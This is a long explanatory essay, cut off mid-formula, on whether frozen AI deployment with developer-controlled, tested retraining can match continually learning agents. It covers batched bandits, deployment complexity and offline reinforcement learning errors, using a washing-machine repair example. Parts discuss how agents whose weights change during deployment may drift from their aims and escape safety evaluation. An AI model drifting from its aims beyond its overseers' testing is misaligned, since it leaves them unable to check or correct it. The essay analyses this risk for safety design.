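# Frozen deployment with developer-controlled retraining as a substitute for online exploration

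## What frozen deployment is and the argument for it

Frozen deployment means using an AI agent whose weights do not change while it works. The weights are the adjustable numbers in a model that hold what it learned in training. Between releases, the developer may collect data, run experiments, train the model further and test the result, which is called developer-controlled retraining. Companies supply current language models in roughly this way. The alternative is an agent that keeps learning on the job, as a human employee does, so its weights change as it works. Can frozen deployment with periodic retraining match such an agent in capability, and how much safety does the developer gain by it?

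The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. As an everyday example of its absence, the essay describes someone who explains a topic to a language model, opens a new conversation on the same topic, and finds that by default the model doesn't remember the explanation. A blog post, *Continual Learning* (2025), is pessimistic about the trend. It starts from a paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that measures AI systems against the categories psychologists use for human cognitive ability, and the post finds effectively no progress on long-term memory storage.

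### A repair agent

Suppose a company deploys an agent to handle one million repair requests for washing machines that will not drain. For each request, the agent reads the customer's description, picks one of ten repair procedures and sends the instructions to a technician. The agent then receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The reward is 1 if the machine works afterwards and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to increase the reward it collects. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick a procedure based on the description.

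Suppose the standard procedure fixes 80% of machines, one neglected procedure fixes 90%, and the other eight fix 70% each, but nobody knows these rates at the start. An agent that always uses the standard procedure leaves 100,000 machines broken that the best procedure would have fixed. Researchers call this shortfall regret, meaning the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

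To find the neglected procedure, somebody has to try it. Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. It is separate from how the results are used for training. In online learning, the agent's weights change with experience while it acts. In offline reinforcement learning, the developer trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded actions and outcomes, with no new trials. Real cases are more complicated than this example because the best procedure may depend on the make of the machine, manufacturers bring out new models, and a bad repair can flood a kitchen.

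### Three choices that people run together

Discussions of learning agents tend to merge three decisions that a developer can make separately: where exploration happens, when the weights change, and who decides what the agent learns from and whether to deploy the new version. In animals, these aren't separate. An animal explores as it goes about its life, and its brain changes along the way without anyone approving the changes.

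A frozen policy can explore without changing its weights, for instance by using the standard procedure on 90% of requests and choosing one of the ten at random on the rest. After 100,000 requests, the company's log holds about 10,000 random trials, or about 1,000 for each procedure, which is enough to estimate each success rate to within about three percentage points. A random choice succeeds 73% of the time on average, against 80% for the standard procedure, so the trials result in a modest loss of about 700 successful repairs. However, the frozen agent cannot use the log, so it still follows the same policy on request 100,001 as on the first.

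Conversely, an agent can update constantly and never explore. Suppose it takes its initial estimates from the manufacturer's manual, which gives 80% for the standard procedure and 70% for each of the other nine. It always chooses the procedure with the highest estimate, and each result adjusts the estimate for the procedure it used. This is online learning, with a million updates over a million requests. But the estimate for the standard procedure stays near 80% (assuming it rests on so many past jobs that a run of bad luck barely changes it), and the other nine estimates never change because the agent never uses those procedures. It finishes the million requests without trying the procedure that works best.

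Keeping the weights fixed during deployment does not guarantee that developers control retraining. A company could have a script retrain the model every night on that day's log and deploy the new version each morning. The weights would stay fixed all day, but no person would choose the training data or test the model before customers used it. For safety purposes, this is closer to online learning than to developer-controlled retraining.

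The company can run the risky trials in a workshop full of broken washing machines, or in a simulation of them. So a proof that capable agents need exploration would not show that they must explore on customers' machines, or that their weights must change during deployment.

### Byrnes on curiosity

Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, gave the question its present form. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays he has kept revising since, concerns a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. He divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, starts out with useless outputs and learns from scratch within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on genetically specified circuitry and sends rewards to the learning part.

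Byrnes includes a curiosity drive among those rewards, with a question mark. This would be a reward for novelty or new information as such. He assumes that AGI will also need one to work. Part of his evidence is the history of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points come so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never earns any. Researchers made progress on the game after they began rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. Curiosity alone would not be enough, though, because nothing directs it. Byrnes imagines an agent that spends eternity finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology.

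Byrnes regards the need as a bootstrapping problem at the start of training. An agent that knows nothing about the world or itself can't work out that information is useful, so the reward has to push it towards information. A knowledgeable agent that is trying to invent a better solar cell has learned from experience that looking into surprises tends to help, so it will look into them for the sake of the solar cell. People do this too. Byrnes mentions reading a very dull book because it might help with something he badly wanted to do, even though his curiosity pulled him towards anything else.

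Suppose the repair agent's manual rates a procedure ten percentage points below the standard one, but there is a one in a hundred chance that it is really ten points above. Trying it on 1,000 of a million requests loses about 100 repairs. If the procedure is better, using it on the remaining 999,000 requests yields 99,900 extra repairs, so the expected gain is 999. That is about ten times the loss, which justifies the trial for any agent that cares only about the total number of repairs, even without a bonus for novelty. However, this holds only if the agent can use what it learns on later requests. An agent with frozen weights and no memory between requests can't, so it has no reason of its own to experiment. The developer now has the reason to explore, and must either build trials into the policy or run them elsewhere.

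Byrnes's reason for switching curiosity off concerns what the agent is trying to do rather than how well it does it. He does not want an AI that finds him in a burning house and feels torn between rescuing him and observing how people behave when they are on fire. A reader objected that an agent without curiosity might fail to update its decisions when situations change, for example by overlooking a fire hose. Byrnes replied that one could insist a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, plays superbly without one because it learned when the queen matters. This counters the claim that a useful behaviour always needs its own reward. It is less convincing for an agent in a changing world, since AlphaZero learned from an enormous number of practice games and the rules of chess were the same afterwards.

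It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They start by learning from a vast amount of human text, so the helpless early phase that makes curiosity necessary for Byrnes may be short or absent. Byrnes considers language models and brain-like AGI too different for good behaviour in language models to be much evidence of how brain-like AGI would behave.

### Solving the problem once

Byrnes takes a firmer line on continual learning. His main argument uses an example in which a system encounters two conflicting expectations during training: demand curves usually slope down, yet many studies find that a minimum wage does not cause unemployment. The system develops a subtler view that reconciles them, and can build on that view from then on. If the same thing happens after deployment, a brain-like system handles it with the same algorithm and gets the same result. In a language model,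 training changes the weights, but deployment changes only the activations, the temporary numbers computed as the model processes its input. The model's designers must therefore solve the problem of making sense of new things and building on them twice, by two different methods. Byrnes thinks this is more or less the core problem of AGI, and he sees needing to solve it only once as a strong argument for continual learning. He adds that a person without continual learning would have complete anterograde amnesia, unable to form any new memories.

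Some of Byrnes's readers doubted that brains solve the problem once. One compared people's working memory and long-term memory to a language model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time) and weights. Another noted that the sedative Rohypnol stops people from forming long-term memories but seems to leave them able to recall a name from a couple of minutes earlier. This reader suggested that the brain writes to a temporary store first and consolidates it later, mostly during sleep. If so, human learning has something in common with logging by day and retraining by night. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks the hippocampus, a part of the cortex, changes its synapses after a single experience and keeps those memories, while most of the cortex needs several repetitions. He found the point about the drug mildly surprising and did not claim to know the biochemistry.

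The neuroscience may not settle much either way. Using one mechanism for everything is an economical design, which is a reason to expect somebody to build it, but that doesn't show that two mechanisms couldn't do the job together.

Byrnes argues that continual learning is bad for safety, because an agent that starts out with good aims may not keep them as it learns. He also argues that continual learning, or at least something with similar effects, is essential for capability. He can picture designs that aren't called continual learning but have the same effects, and he expects them to raise the same safety problem. This conflict seems hard to avoid, because a system that can take in new ideas at work may also change its aims, whatever the mechanism, while a system that can't may be no use for inventing technology, which is much of what people hope to get from AGI.

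Developer-controlled retraining aims to produce new ideas without unsupervised drift. The weights are still updated on what the agents encounter, but in batches, and the developer can test each new version before anyone relies on it. Byrnes has not ruled this out. His *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that a model with fixed weights cannot reproduce in its activations what a real learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. His example is a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra. A reader then suggested a cycle in which the model learns something from its input, turns it into training data, and is trained further on that data. Byrnes answered that such a system "might or might not exist" and was outside his subject. If it worked, he said, the continual learning would come from the code that assembles the data and runs the training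 in a loop. Developer-controlled retraining is that loop with a developer in charge and tests before each release. Another participant in the debate shares his doubts about fixed weights but would bet, weakly, that occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning is enough.

### The argument in seven premises

The case for substituting frozen deployment and retraining for online exploration rests on seven premises.

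1. **Few redeployments suffice.** A developer can reach a near-optimal policy after putting only a handful of successive versions to work. In the repair example one replacement is nearly enough. If the first version makes random trials on 10% of the first 100,000 requests and its successor uses the best procedure on the other 900,000, total regret is about 10,700 repairs, against 100,000 for never learning. But ten separate procedures with a clear result each time are an easy case. Some skills only come within reach after the agent has mastered others.

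2. **Logged data can improve a policy.** Records of what earlier versions did, and how it turned out, contain enough to train a better one. Two engineering problems stand in the way for language models: turning records of work into useful training examples, and adding new knowledge without damaging old abilities. Logs also have gaps. If no technician ever tried the neglected procedure, the log holds no evidence that it works.

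3. **A short online phase closes most of the remaining gap.** After training on logs, the developer lets the agent learn from fresh trials for a limited period and then freezes it again. The premise fails if the agent needs so many fresh trials that the short phase turns into permanent online learning.

4. **Exploration can move to environments that the developer runs.** The workshop and the simulation can stand in for customers' homes. How well depends on the likeness: a simulated pump that never clogs with hair will teach the agent the wrong procedure.

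5. **In-context learning handles local novelty.** In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from text or data in the model's input, with the weights unchanged. An agent that meets an unfamiliar valve can read the manual, have the technician try something and take account of the result, all within one job. This covers only what the agent can come to understand with the concepts it already has.

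6. **Retraining lag is tolerable.** The lag is the time from a change in the world to the release of a model trained on data that show it. If a new washing machine breaks down in a new way, the frozen agent may repeat the same wrong repair on every such machine until the next release.

7. **Freezing buys safety worth its cost.** The claim starts from testing. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, evaluators of a frozen model examine a fixed object, which is meant to be the one that ships, and their findings hold until the next discrete update. Whether that protects anyone depends on how much the tests catch, and on how much a frozen agent can still do wrong.

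The argument does not need every premise at full strength. A faithful simulation reduces the number of live trials, and with it the number of releases. Good in-context learning makes a longer lag bearable, because the agent can cope with more of what is new in the meantime. And a developer with many copies of the agent at work has an advantage that the comparison with a single human learner hides. A thousand copies that each learned alone would see 1,000 requests apiece, or 100 trials per procedure if they did nothing but experiment. The developer can pool all million. (Copies that learn online could pool their experience too, at the price of sending every untested lesson to all of them.)

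In AI safety, the "alignment tax" is the capability, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. The premises about capability amount to a claim that freezing has a low alignment tax. Freezing could still be defensible if the tax were moderate, since a developer might accept slower progress, or machines that stay broken until the next release. The argument would be in serious trouble if some abilities arise only in an agent whose weights change in the middle of the job, because more frequent releases, larger logs and better workshops would not supply them.

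## How many times an agent must be redeployed to learn

The first premise is that a few frozen releases can substitute for constant updating. Statisticians studied a simple version of this question before language models existed, mostly with clinical trials in mind. In such a trial, doctors treat patients in groups and use the results from one group to decide how to treat the next. Each group is like one frozen release of an agent.

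### Choosing between two procedures

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In a *batched* bandit, the T choices fall into M batches, and the agent can use only the results of earlier batches. If M = 1, a single release makes every choice and never learns, while if M = T, the agent updates after each choice.

In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues analysed the case of two arms. Their policy splits the requests in the first batch equally between the arms, then runs a statistical test. If one arm is clearly better, the policy uses it from then on. Otherwise it splits the next batch equally too. If the test is still inconclusive when the last batch starts, the policy picks the arm with the higher average reward so far. It doesn't explore in the last batch because there is no later batch in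 which to use the information.

The remaining question is how long each batch should be. After s requests, a developer can detect a difference in success rates of roughly 1/√s and may miss anything smaller. So if a batch starts after s requests and runs until request t, the agent loses at most about t/√s repairs in it. In the first batch the developer knows nothing, so the loss could be as large as the batch itself. The worst batch dominates the total, and the best schedule therefore makes the possible loss equal in all of them. Call this common loss a. The first batch ends at request a, the second at a × √a = a^(3/2), the third at a^(7/4), and batch M at a^(2 − 2^(1−M)). The last batch has to end at request T, which gives

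a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

Regret grows at this rate, leaving out constants and logarithms. For two repair procedures and a million requests, the formula gives:

| Releases (M) | Exponent of T | Requests after which the policy changes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 and 139,000 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 | 1,600 |
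| Unlimited | 1/2 | every request | 1,000 |

The second release accounts for most of the improvement, and releases after the fourth add little. Perchet and colleagues prove that about log₂(log T) batches are enough to match the rate of unlimited updating over T requests. That is between three and four batches for a million requests, and only one more for a trillion. They also prove that no policy with M batches can beat the rate in the table by more than logarithmic factors.

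These figures assume the worst-case gap between the two procedures, which is about one percentage point with two releases. A gap that small may not show up in the first 10,000 requests, and using the wrong procedure for the other 990,000 would lose 9,900 repairs. The gap between the standard procedure and the neglected one is ten points, which is much easier to detect. The first release would use the worse procedure 5,000 times and lose about 500 repairs, and the second would almost certainly use the right one.

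Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of arms, K, which multiplies the worst-case regret by about √K. Their policy tries all the surviving arms equally often and drops the ones that have fallen clearly behind at the end of each batch. Suppose the company does this with all ten procedures for the first 10,000 requests. Each procedure gets 1,000 trials, the company loses about 1,700 repairs, and the next release can use the best procedure for the remaining 990,000 requests. The earlier plan, which let the same number of trials trickle in over 100,000 requests, lost 9,000 more because the standard procedure handled the rest. (A cautious company might still prefer the trickle, since a bad procedure then floods fewer kitchens before anyone notices.)

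The timing of releases matters as much as their number. If the four releases were equally long, the first would handle 250,000 requests. With two procedures and a ten-point gap between them, it would lose 12,500 repairs before anyone acted on the results. Under the schedule in the table, the first release handles 1,600 requests and loses about 80 repairs. Those requests provide enough data to show a ten-point gap, and the later releases are longer in case the gap is smaller. Gao and colleagues prove that letting the developer choose each release date after seeing the results so far barely improves on the best schedule fixed in advance.

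Three or four releases are not enough to meet a stricter standard, which is to come close to the regret of a constantly updating agent for every possible gap, since nobody knows the gap in advance. When the gap is large, such an agent can stop exploring very early. With a ten-point gap and a million requests, its regret is on the order of 100 repairs. Meeting this standard takes a number of batches that grows with log T, or about 14 for a million requests if one ignores constants. I think this matters little in the repair example, because the difference between losing 100 repairs and losing 500 is tiny out of a million requests.

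Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations comparing their five-batch policy with UCB2, an established algorithm that updates more often. The arms had average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. UCB2 generally had lower regret, but the five-batch policy did better with normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 choices, even though UCB2 used roughly 50 batches. Using fewer batches can also save years when results arrive slowly. For a study that measures infections six months after treatment, Perchet and colleagues calculate that their policy would take 1.5 years, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years.

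*Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a more realistic setting, where the best action depends on the case, as the best repair for a machine may depend on its make. The algorithm estimates an action's value from the most similar past cases. Its batch lengths are again set so that no single batch dominates the regret, and its regret matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

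All of this requires that the early releases try both procedures and that the success rates don't change. If the first three of four releases use only the standard procedure, the company reaches the fourth knowing nothing about the alternative, and is no better off than if it had made only one release. Once a policy has committed to one procedure, it stops trying the other, so the company can't tell if the other becomes better. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) bounds the loss over a series of deployments in a world that occasionally changes, but it assumes a minimum chance of trying every action in every situation.

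### Tasks with many steps

A bandit problem ends after one choice. Most work people want from AI agents takes many steps, and an agent can't practise the later steps until it gets through the earlier ones.

Researchers have counted policy changes in such tasks in two main ways. One is switching cost, the number of times the learner replaces the policy in use. The survey *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives practical reasons to keep it low, such as the expense of updating a fleet of autonomous vehicles. An agent that never changes its policy has a switching cost of zero, so a low count is useful only if the learner also ends up with a good policy.

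Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that algorithms with low switching cost usually determine when to switch, which is awkward for a company that needs weeks to test a new version. They define *deployment complexity* instead. An algorithm has deployment complexity K if, after K deployments, it returns a policy that is very probably within a chosen margin of the best one. Each deployment may collect up to N complete attempts at the task, and the developer fixes N in advance. N may be large but not exponentially large, because otherwise one deployment could try practically every policy.

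They prove their results for linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a task with many steps. At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and both the reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on that state and action. In the linear version, the rewards and chances are weighted sums of d known features with unknown weights. The task lasts H steps.

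The lower bound depends on whether the agent can randomise. If each deployed policy is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, learning takes at least on the order of dH deployments in the worst case. If the developer can deploy any policy, including random mixtures, it takes at least on the order of H/⌈log_d(NH)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In both cases, longer tasks need more deployments. Huang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that long tasks do not need much more *data* than bandit problems.

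The proof uses something like a corridor of rooms. Each room has d doors, one leading to the next room and the others to dead ends. Near the far end, one door has a slightly better payoff than the rest, and the agent has to find it. The agent can't learn which door to take in the later rooms from what it sees in the first ones.

Suppose a corridor has 100 rooms with ten doors each, and each release makes a million attempts. An agent that picks doors at random gets through five rooms once in 100,000 attempts, so about ten attempts in the first release will get that far, and almost none will get much further. The developer then trains a second version that goes straight through the first five rooms and picks at random after that. At five rooms per release, the corridor takes 20 releases. Increasing the attempts per release to ten million adds only one room per release, so the corridor still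 takes 17 releases.

The proven minimum is lower than this because the bound is loose. For arbitrary policies it is (H − 2)/(2⌈log_d(NH)⌉), which is 98/16 here, so the developer needs at least seven releases. For deterministic policies it is (d − 1)(H − 1)/2, or at least 446 releases. A deterministic agent needs more because it takes the same doors every time, so its million attempts test only one route. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm for agents that can randomise, which needs only H deployments. It explores the task one layer at a time, but may need a great deal of data if some situations are hard to reach.

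Real tasks can have this structure. Huang and colleagues mention multi-stage medical treatment, where a patient who gets no benefit from one stage may refuse the next, so doctors collect little data about later stages. They also mention Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A beginner never sees positions in which most of the bricks are gone.

But the corridor is a worst case, and I think current language models are usually in a better position, for two reasons. The first is that training on human text makes their early choices better than random. Suppose it lets a model choose the right door half the time instead of a tenth of the time. Then about 15 of a million attempts get through 16 rooms, and the corridor takes seven releases instead of 20. Prior knowledge helps far more here than extra data. It would help least where nobody has written anything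 useful about the next step, such as in inventing new technology.

The second reason is that deployment complexity counts every change in the policy that collects data, wherever that policy runs. A developer who can reproduce the task in-house can change the policy thousands of times between two public releases, or start the agent in room 50. The lower bound applies to public releases only when the later rooms can't be reproduced outside customers' homes.

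### Learning to run in five deployments

The main experimental evidence for the premise is older than these lower bounds. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, introduced the term "deployment efficiency" and tested an algorithm called BREMEN on four simulated robots that have to learn to move forward: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The policy starts out random, and each round has the same steps:

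1. The current policy controls the robot for 100,000 or 200,000 transitions without changing. A transition is one step of movement, recorded as the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. The algorithm trains five neural networks on all the data so far. These are dynamics models, which predict the robot's next state from its current state and action.
3. It trains a new policy to imitate the one that collected the latest data. This copy, with some randomness added, is the starting point for improvement.
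4. The policy practises in imagination. The dynamics models generate sequences of 250 or 1,000 steps, and the algorithm picks one of the five at random for each step, so that the policy can't rely on the mistakes of any single model.
5. The algorithm improves the policy on these imagined sequences in thousands of small updates. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy fairly close to behaviour that the data cover.
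6. The improved policy goes back to the robot and collects the next batch.

BREMEN learned successful policies in five deployments for Ant and HalfCheetah and ten for Hopper and Walker2d. Several other algorithms, given the same number of deployments and amount of data, often barely improved. Two of these, BCQ and BRAC, were offline methods that the researchers reran after each new batch. Offline methods are prone to extrapolation error (wrong value estimates for actions that the data don't contain), and researchers had mostly tuned these two on datasets of about a million transitions. In a separate test on 50,000 recorded transitions from HalfCheetah, BREMEN scored 5,823, plain imitation of the recorded behaviour 4,230, BCQ 1,319 and BRAC −597. A few deployments can therefore be enough, but only with an algorithm that can learn from small batches.

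Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, learned from substantially fewer transitions than BREMEN when it could update after every one. But this took between 100,000 and 500,000 deployments, which would be impractical if each version needed testing. Matsushima and colleagues also acknowledge that BREMEN's final performance was sometimes worse than that of unrestricted SAC.

Huang and colleagues caution that these experiments don't show that a constant number of deployments is enough in general. Running is easier to learn than the corridor task, which may explain why five deployments were enough even though each attempt can last 1,000 steps and the lower bound grows with the length of the task. The robot gets reward for forward speed from the first step, so even clumsy movements show which way to improve, whereas the agent in the corridor gets no hint until it finds the right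 door. The policies were also tiny by current standards, with two layers of 200 units.

The count of five to ten deployments also leaves out tuning. The researchers compared how the robots performed with different numbers of updates between deployments, amounts of random noise, and numbers of dynamics models. Each setting they tried took another run of deployments. Extra runs are easy to do in a simulator, but a company that could experiment only on customers would have to do them all on customers or guess the right settings the first time.

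Another experiment shows why redeploying helps. BREMEN was given a million transitions at once, with no further deployments. It scored 8,055 on HalfCheetah and 2,058 on Hopper when the data came from a partly trained policy, but 3,627 and 270 when the data came from a robot moving at random. Five deployments of 200,000 transitions each also add up to a million, but after the first round the data come from a robot that has already learned something.

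## Learning from logged data and the errors it produces

A developer who redeploys only a few times has to learn a lot from each log. The second premise is that logs of earlier versions' behaviour contain enough information to train a better version. Copying the logged behaviour is cautious, but the copy performs about as well as the original. To do better, the training algorithm has to work out which actions were good, and this introduces errors that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

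### How an algorithm learns values from a log

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The algorithm multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

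Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe a representative method called fitted Q-iteration. It starts from an arbitrary value function. In each round, it computes a target for every recorded transition:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

Here r is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state. The last part is the current estimate of how much reward the agent can get from s′ onwards if it picks its best action there. Using one estimate to build another is called bootstrapping. The algorithm then fits a new value function, usually a neural network, to the targets and starts the next round. The final policy takes the action with the highest value in each state. DQN, the algorithm DeepMind used to train agents to play Atari games, is close to a neural-network version of this.

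The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but not a′. The maximum runs over every action available in the next state, including those that nobody took there. A neural network outputs a value for these actions too, but the data doesn't keep that value close to the true one. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. The errors can go in either direction, but the maximum selects the values that are too high.

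### Picking the luckiest error

Suppose the company's log covers two of the ten repair procedures. The better of the two is worth 1.0 units of reward, and the log has enough data to estimate this accurately. The other eight are worth 0.5 each. The network has no data on them, so suppose its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

Each of these eight estimates has a 31% chance of exceeding 1.0. The chance that at least one does is 95%, and the highest averages about 1.9. So the learner nearly always picks a procedure worth half as much as the known one, but estimates that it is worth nearly twice as much as the known one.

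A longer log of the same two procedures would not help, because it would only improve two estimates that are already good. More untried procedures would make things worse. With 100, the highest estimate would average about 3.0.

Repeated updates compound the error. Suppose the agent faces the same choice at every step of a long job, with γ = 0.9. Using the known procedure every time is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In each round of fitting, the maximum adds an excess of about 0.9 to the targets, which also carry over nine-tenths of the previous round's excess. The total excess approaches 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, ten times that from a single update. The learner's estimate therefore approaches about 19 for a policy whose actual value is about 5. The inflation also spreads to actions that the log covers well, because their targets include the estimates for the next step.

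Offline training leaves these errors in place because the agent cannot test its estimates. An agent that learned online would start with the same errors but soon correct them. It would try the procedure with the highest estimate, receive 0.5, lower the estimate and move on to the next. On average, only about 2.5 of the eight estimates exceed 1.0. If one trial reveals a procedure's value, the agent loses about 1.2 units of reward before it settles on the known procedure. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates may even help an online agent, since they lead it to collect data where it is most uncertain.

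### Experiments with passive learners

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on the simulated robot Hopper. They trained a standard algorithm for continuous actions, DDPG, on three different logs without letting it control the robot:

- The first log contained a million steps from another DDPG agent's training, with a lot of random noise in its actions so that the data would cover a wide range of behaviour.
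- The second came from an agent that was learning at the same time. Both agents trained on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot.
- The third contained a million transitions from an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three cases, the passive learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. Even with good data from an expert in the third log, it soon learned to choose actions that the expert didn't take.

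The second set-up is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) studied this set-up, which they called tandem learning, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. On 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for its partner. After 100 million steps, the two agents ranked different actions as best in more than 75% of states on average.

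To test whether bootstrapping causes the failure, the researchers gave the passive agent the targets computed by the active agent's network. Its values stopped inflating, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the root cause is a flexible network extrapolating badly to actions with little data. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. It did relatively better when the active agent acted at random more often, because the data then included more of the actions that the active agent did not favour.

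One variant closely resembles frozen deployment. The researchers trained an agent and then split it into two identical copies. They froze one copy, which kept playing to produce data, and continued training the other on those data. The second copy started as a good player and had a huge amount of data from its own policy, but its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. A developer who retrained a released agent on its own logs in this way could get a worse agent.

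However, these experiments used ordinary Q-learning with no protection against extrapolation error and kept only the most recent million transitions for training. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier successes by Agarwal and colleagues, who trained offline on all 200 million transitions from an agent's training history. When they enlarged the passive agent's store of data, its decline slowed but didn't stop. Adding a little of the passive agent's own play to its training data helped most. The gap shrank substantially when that play made up 10–20% of the data and disappeared when it made up half.

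A developer can avoid this fault by training a language model to imitate the logged jobs that turned out well, which requires no estimates for untried actions. But this only teaches the model to do more often what it already did sometimes.

### Three remedies

The main remedies all limit how much the learner relies on estimates for actions outside the data.

**BCQ**, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in the same paper, stays near recorded actions by training a second network to generate actions like those recorded in similar states. It then makes small adjustments to a handful of these proposals and uses the value function to choose among them. BCQ becomes imitation if it has only one proposal and no adjustment, and ordinary Q-learning if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. In the repair example, it would choose between the two recorded procedures and get 1.0.

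BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data on all three kinds of log. On a fourth kind, collected by a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, BCQ strongly outperformed the demonstrator because the value function could separate good actions from bad ones. In a follow-up on Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), existing algorithms trained on data from a single policy did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

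Conservative Q-learning (**CQL**) allows any action but makes its value estimates pessimistic. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data and raises those of recorded actions during training. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under mild conditions, the resulting value estimate for a policy is no higher than the policy's true value.

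A simpler form of pessimism subtracts a penalty from each estimate, which is larger where there are fewer data. Suppose the learner in the worked example subtracts two standard deviations from its estimate for each untried procedure. The highest of the eight adjusted estimates then averages about −0.1, and the chance that the learner picks an untried procedure falls from 95% to 5%.

**IQL**, or implicit Q-learning, never evaluates untried actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum in the Bellman update (the formula for the target above) with an expectile (a lopsided average) of the values of recorded actions. The algorithm fits a state's value V to the values of the actions recorded there, and a setting τ determines how heavily it penalises V for being too low relative to being too high. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches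 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

For example, if half the recorded actions in some state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, then V equals τ, so a setting of 0.7 gives 0.7, compared with a mean of 0.5. A higher setting would bring V closer to the value of the best action but make it more sensitive to noise, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between the two. IQL uses the lopsided average only across actions. It uses an ordinary average across the outcomes of each action, so that a bad procedure that happened to work once doesn't look like a good one.

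### What the remedies cost

Methods that guard against overestimating untried procedures also tend to reject good ones. Suppose one of the eight untried procedures is actually worth 1.5. BCQ and IQL will not choose it, because nobody used it. With the penalty of two standard deviations, its estimate averages −0.5 and has only a 7% chance of beating the known procedure.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) divide the learner's losses by source. One source is spurious correlation, where a poorly covered action looks good by chance, and pessimism eliminates it. Another is intrinsic uncertainty, where the log lacks information about what the best policy would do. They prove that no algorithm can eliminate the losses from intrinsic uncertainty.

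A policy trained on a log can still do better than anyone whose work it records. Suppose one technician diagnoses faults well but repairs them badly, and another does the reverse. The log then contains good diagnoses and good repairs, but never in the same job. Bootstrapping can combine them, because the value of a good diagnosis includes the value of the best recorded repair that can follow it. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, an idealised version of BCQ does at least as well as the recorded policy from any state in the log. It can't find an action that the log doesn't contain.

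Staying close to the logged behaviour also works badly when most of that behaviour is poor. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL was trained on mixtures of expert and random behaviour for two simulated robots, and it performed worse as the random share rose. A company whose first release was poor should therefore expect the second to improve less if training keeps it close to the recorded behaviour.

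### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well the log includes the situations and actions that a new policy would meet and choose. Its standard measure is the concentrability coefficient, C. Chen and Jiang define it by comparing the log with every possible policy. If a policy reaches state s and takes action a at some step with probability ν(s, a), and the pair makes up a share μ(s, a) of the log, then

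ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C

must hold for every policy, step, state and action. If the log uses each of the ten procedures equally often, C is 10. If 90% of requests get the standard procedure and the rest get a random one, each neglected procedure makes up 1% of the log, and C is 100.

A typical error bound appears in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For a task of H steps, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

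2H × √(C × E),

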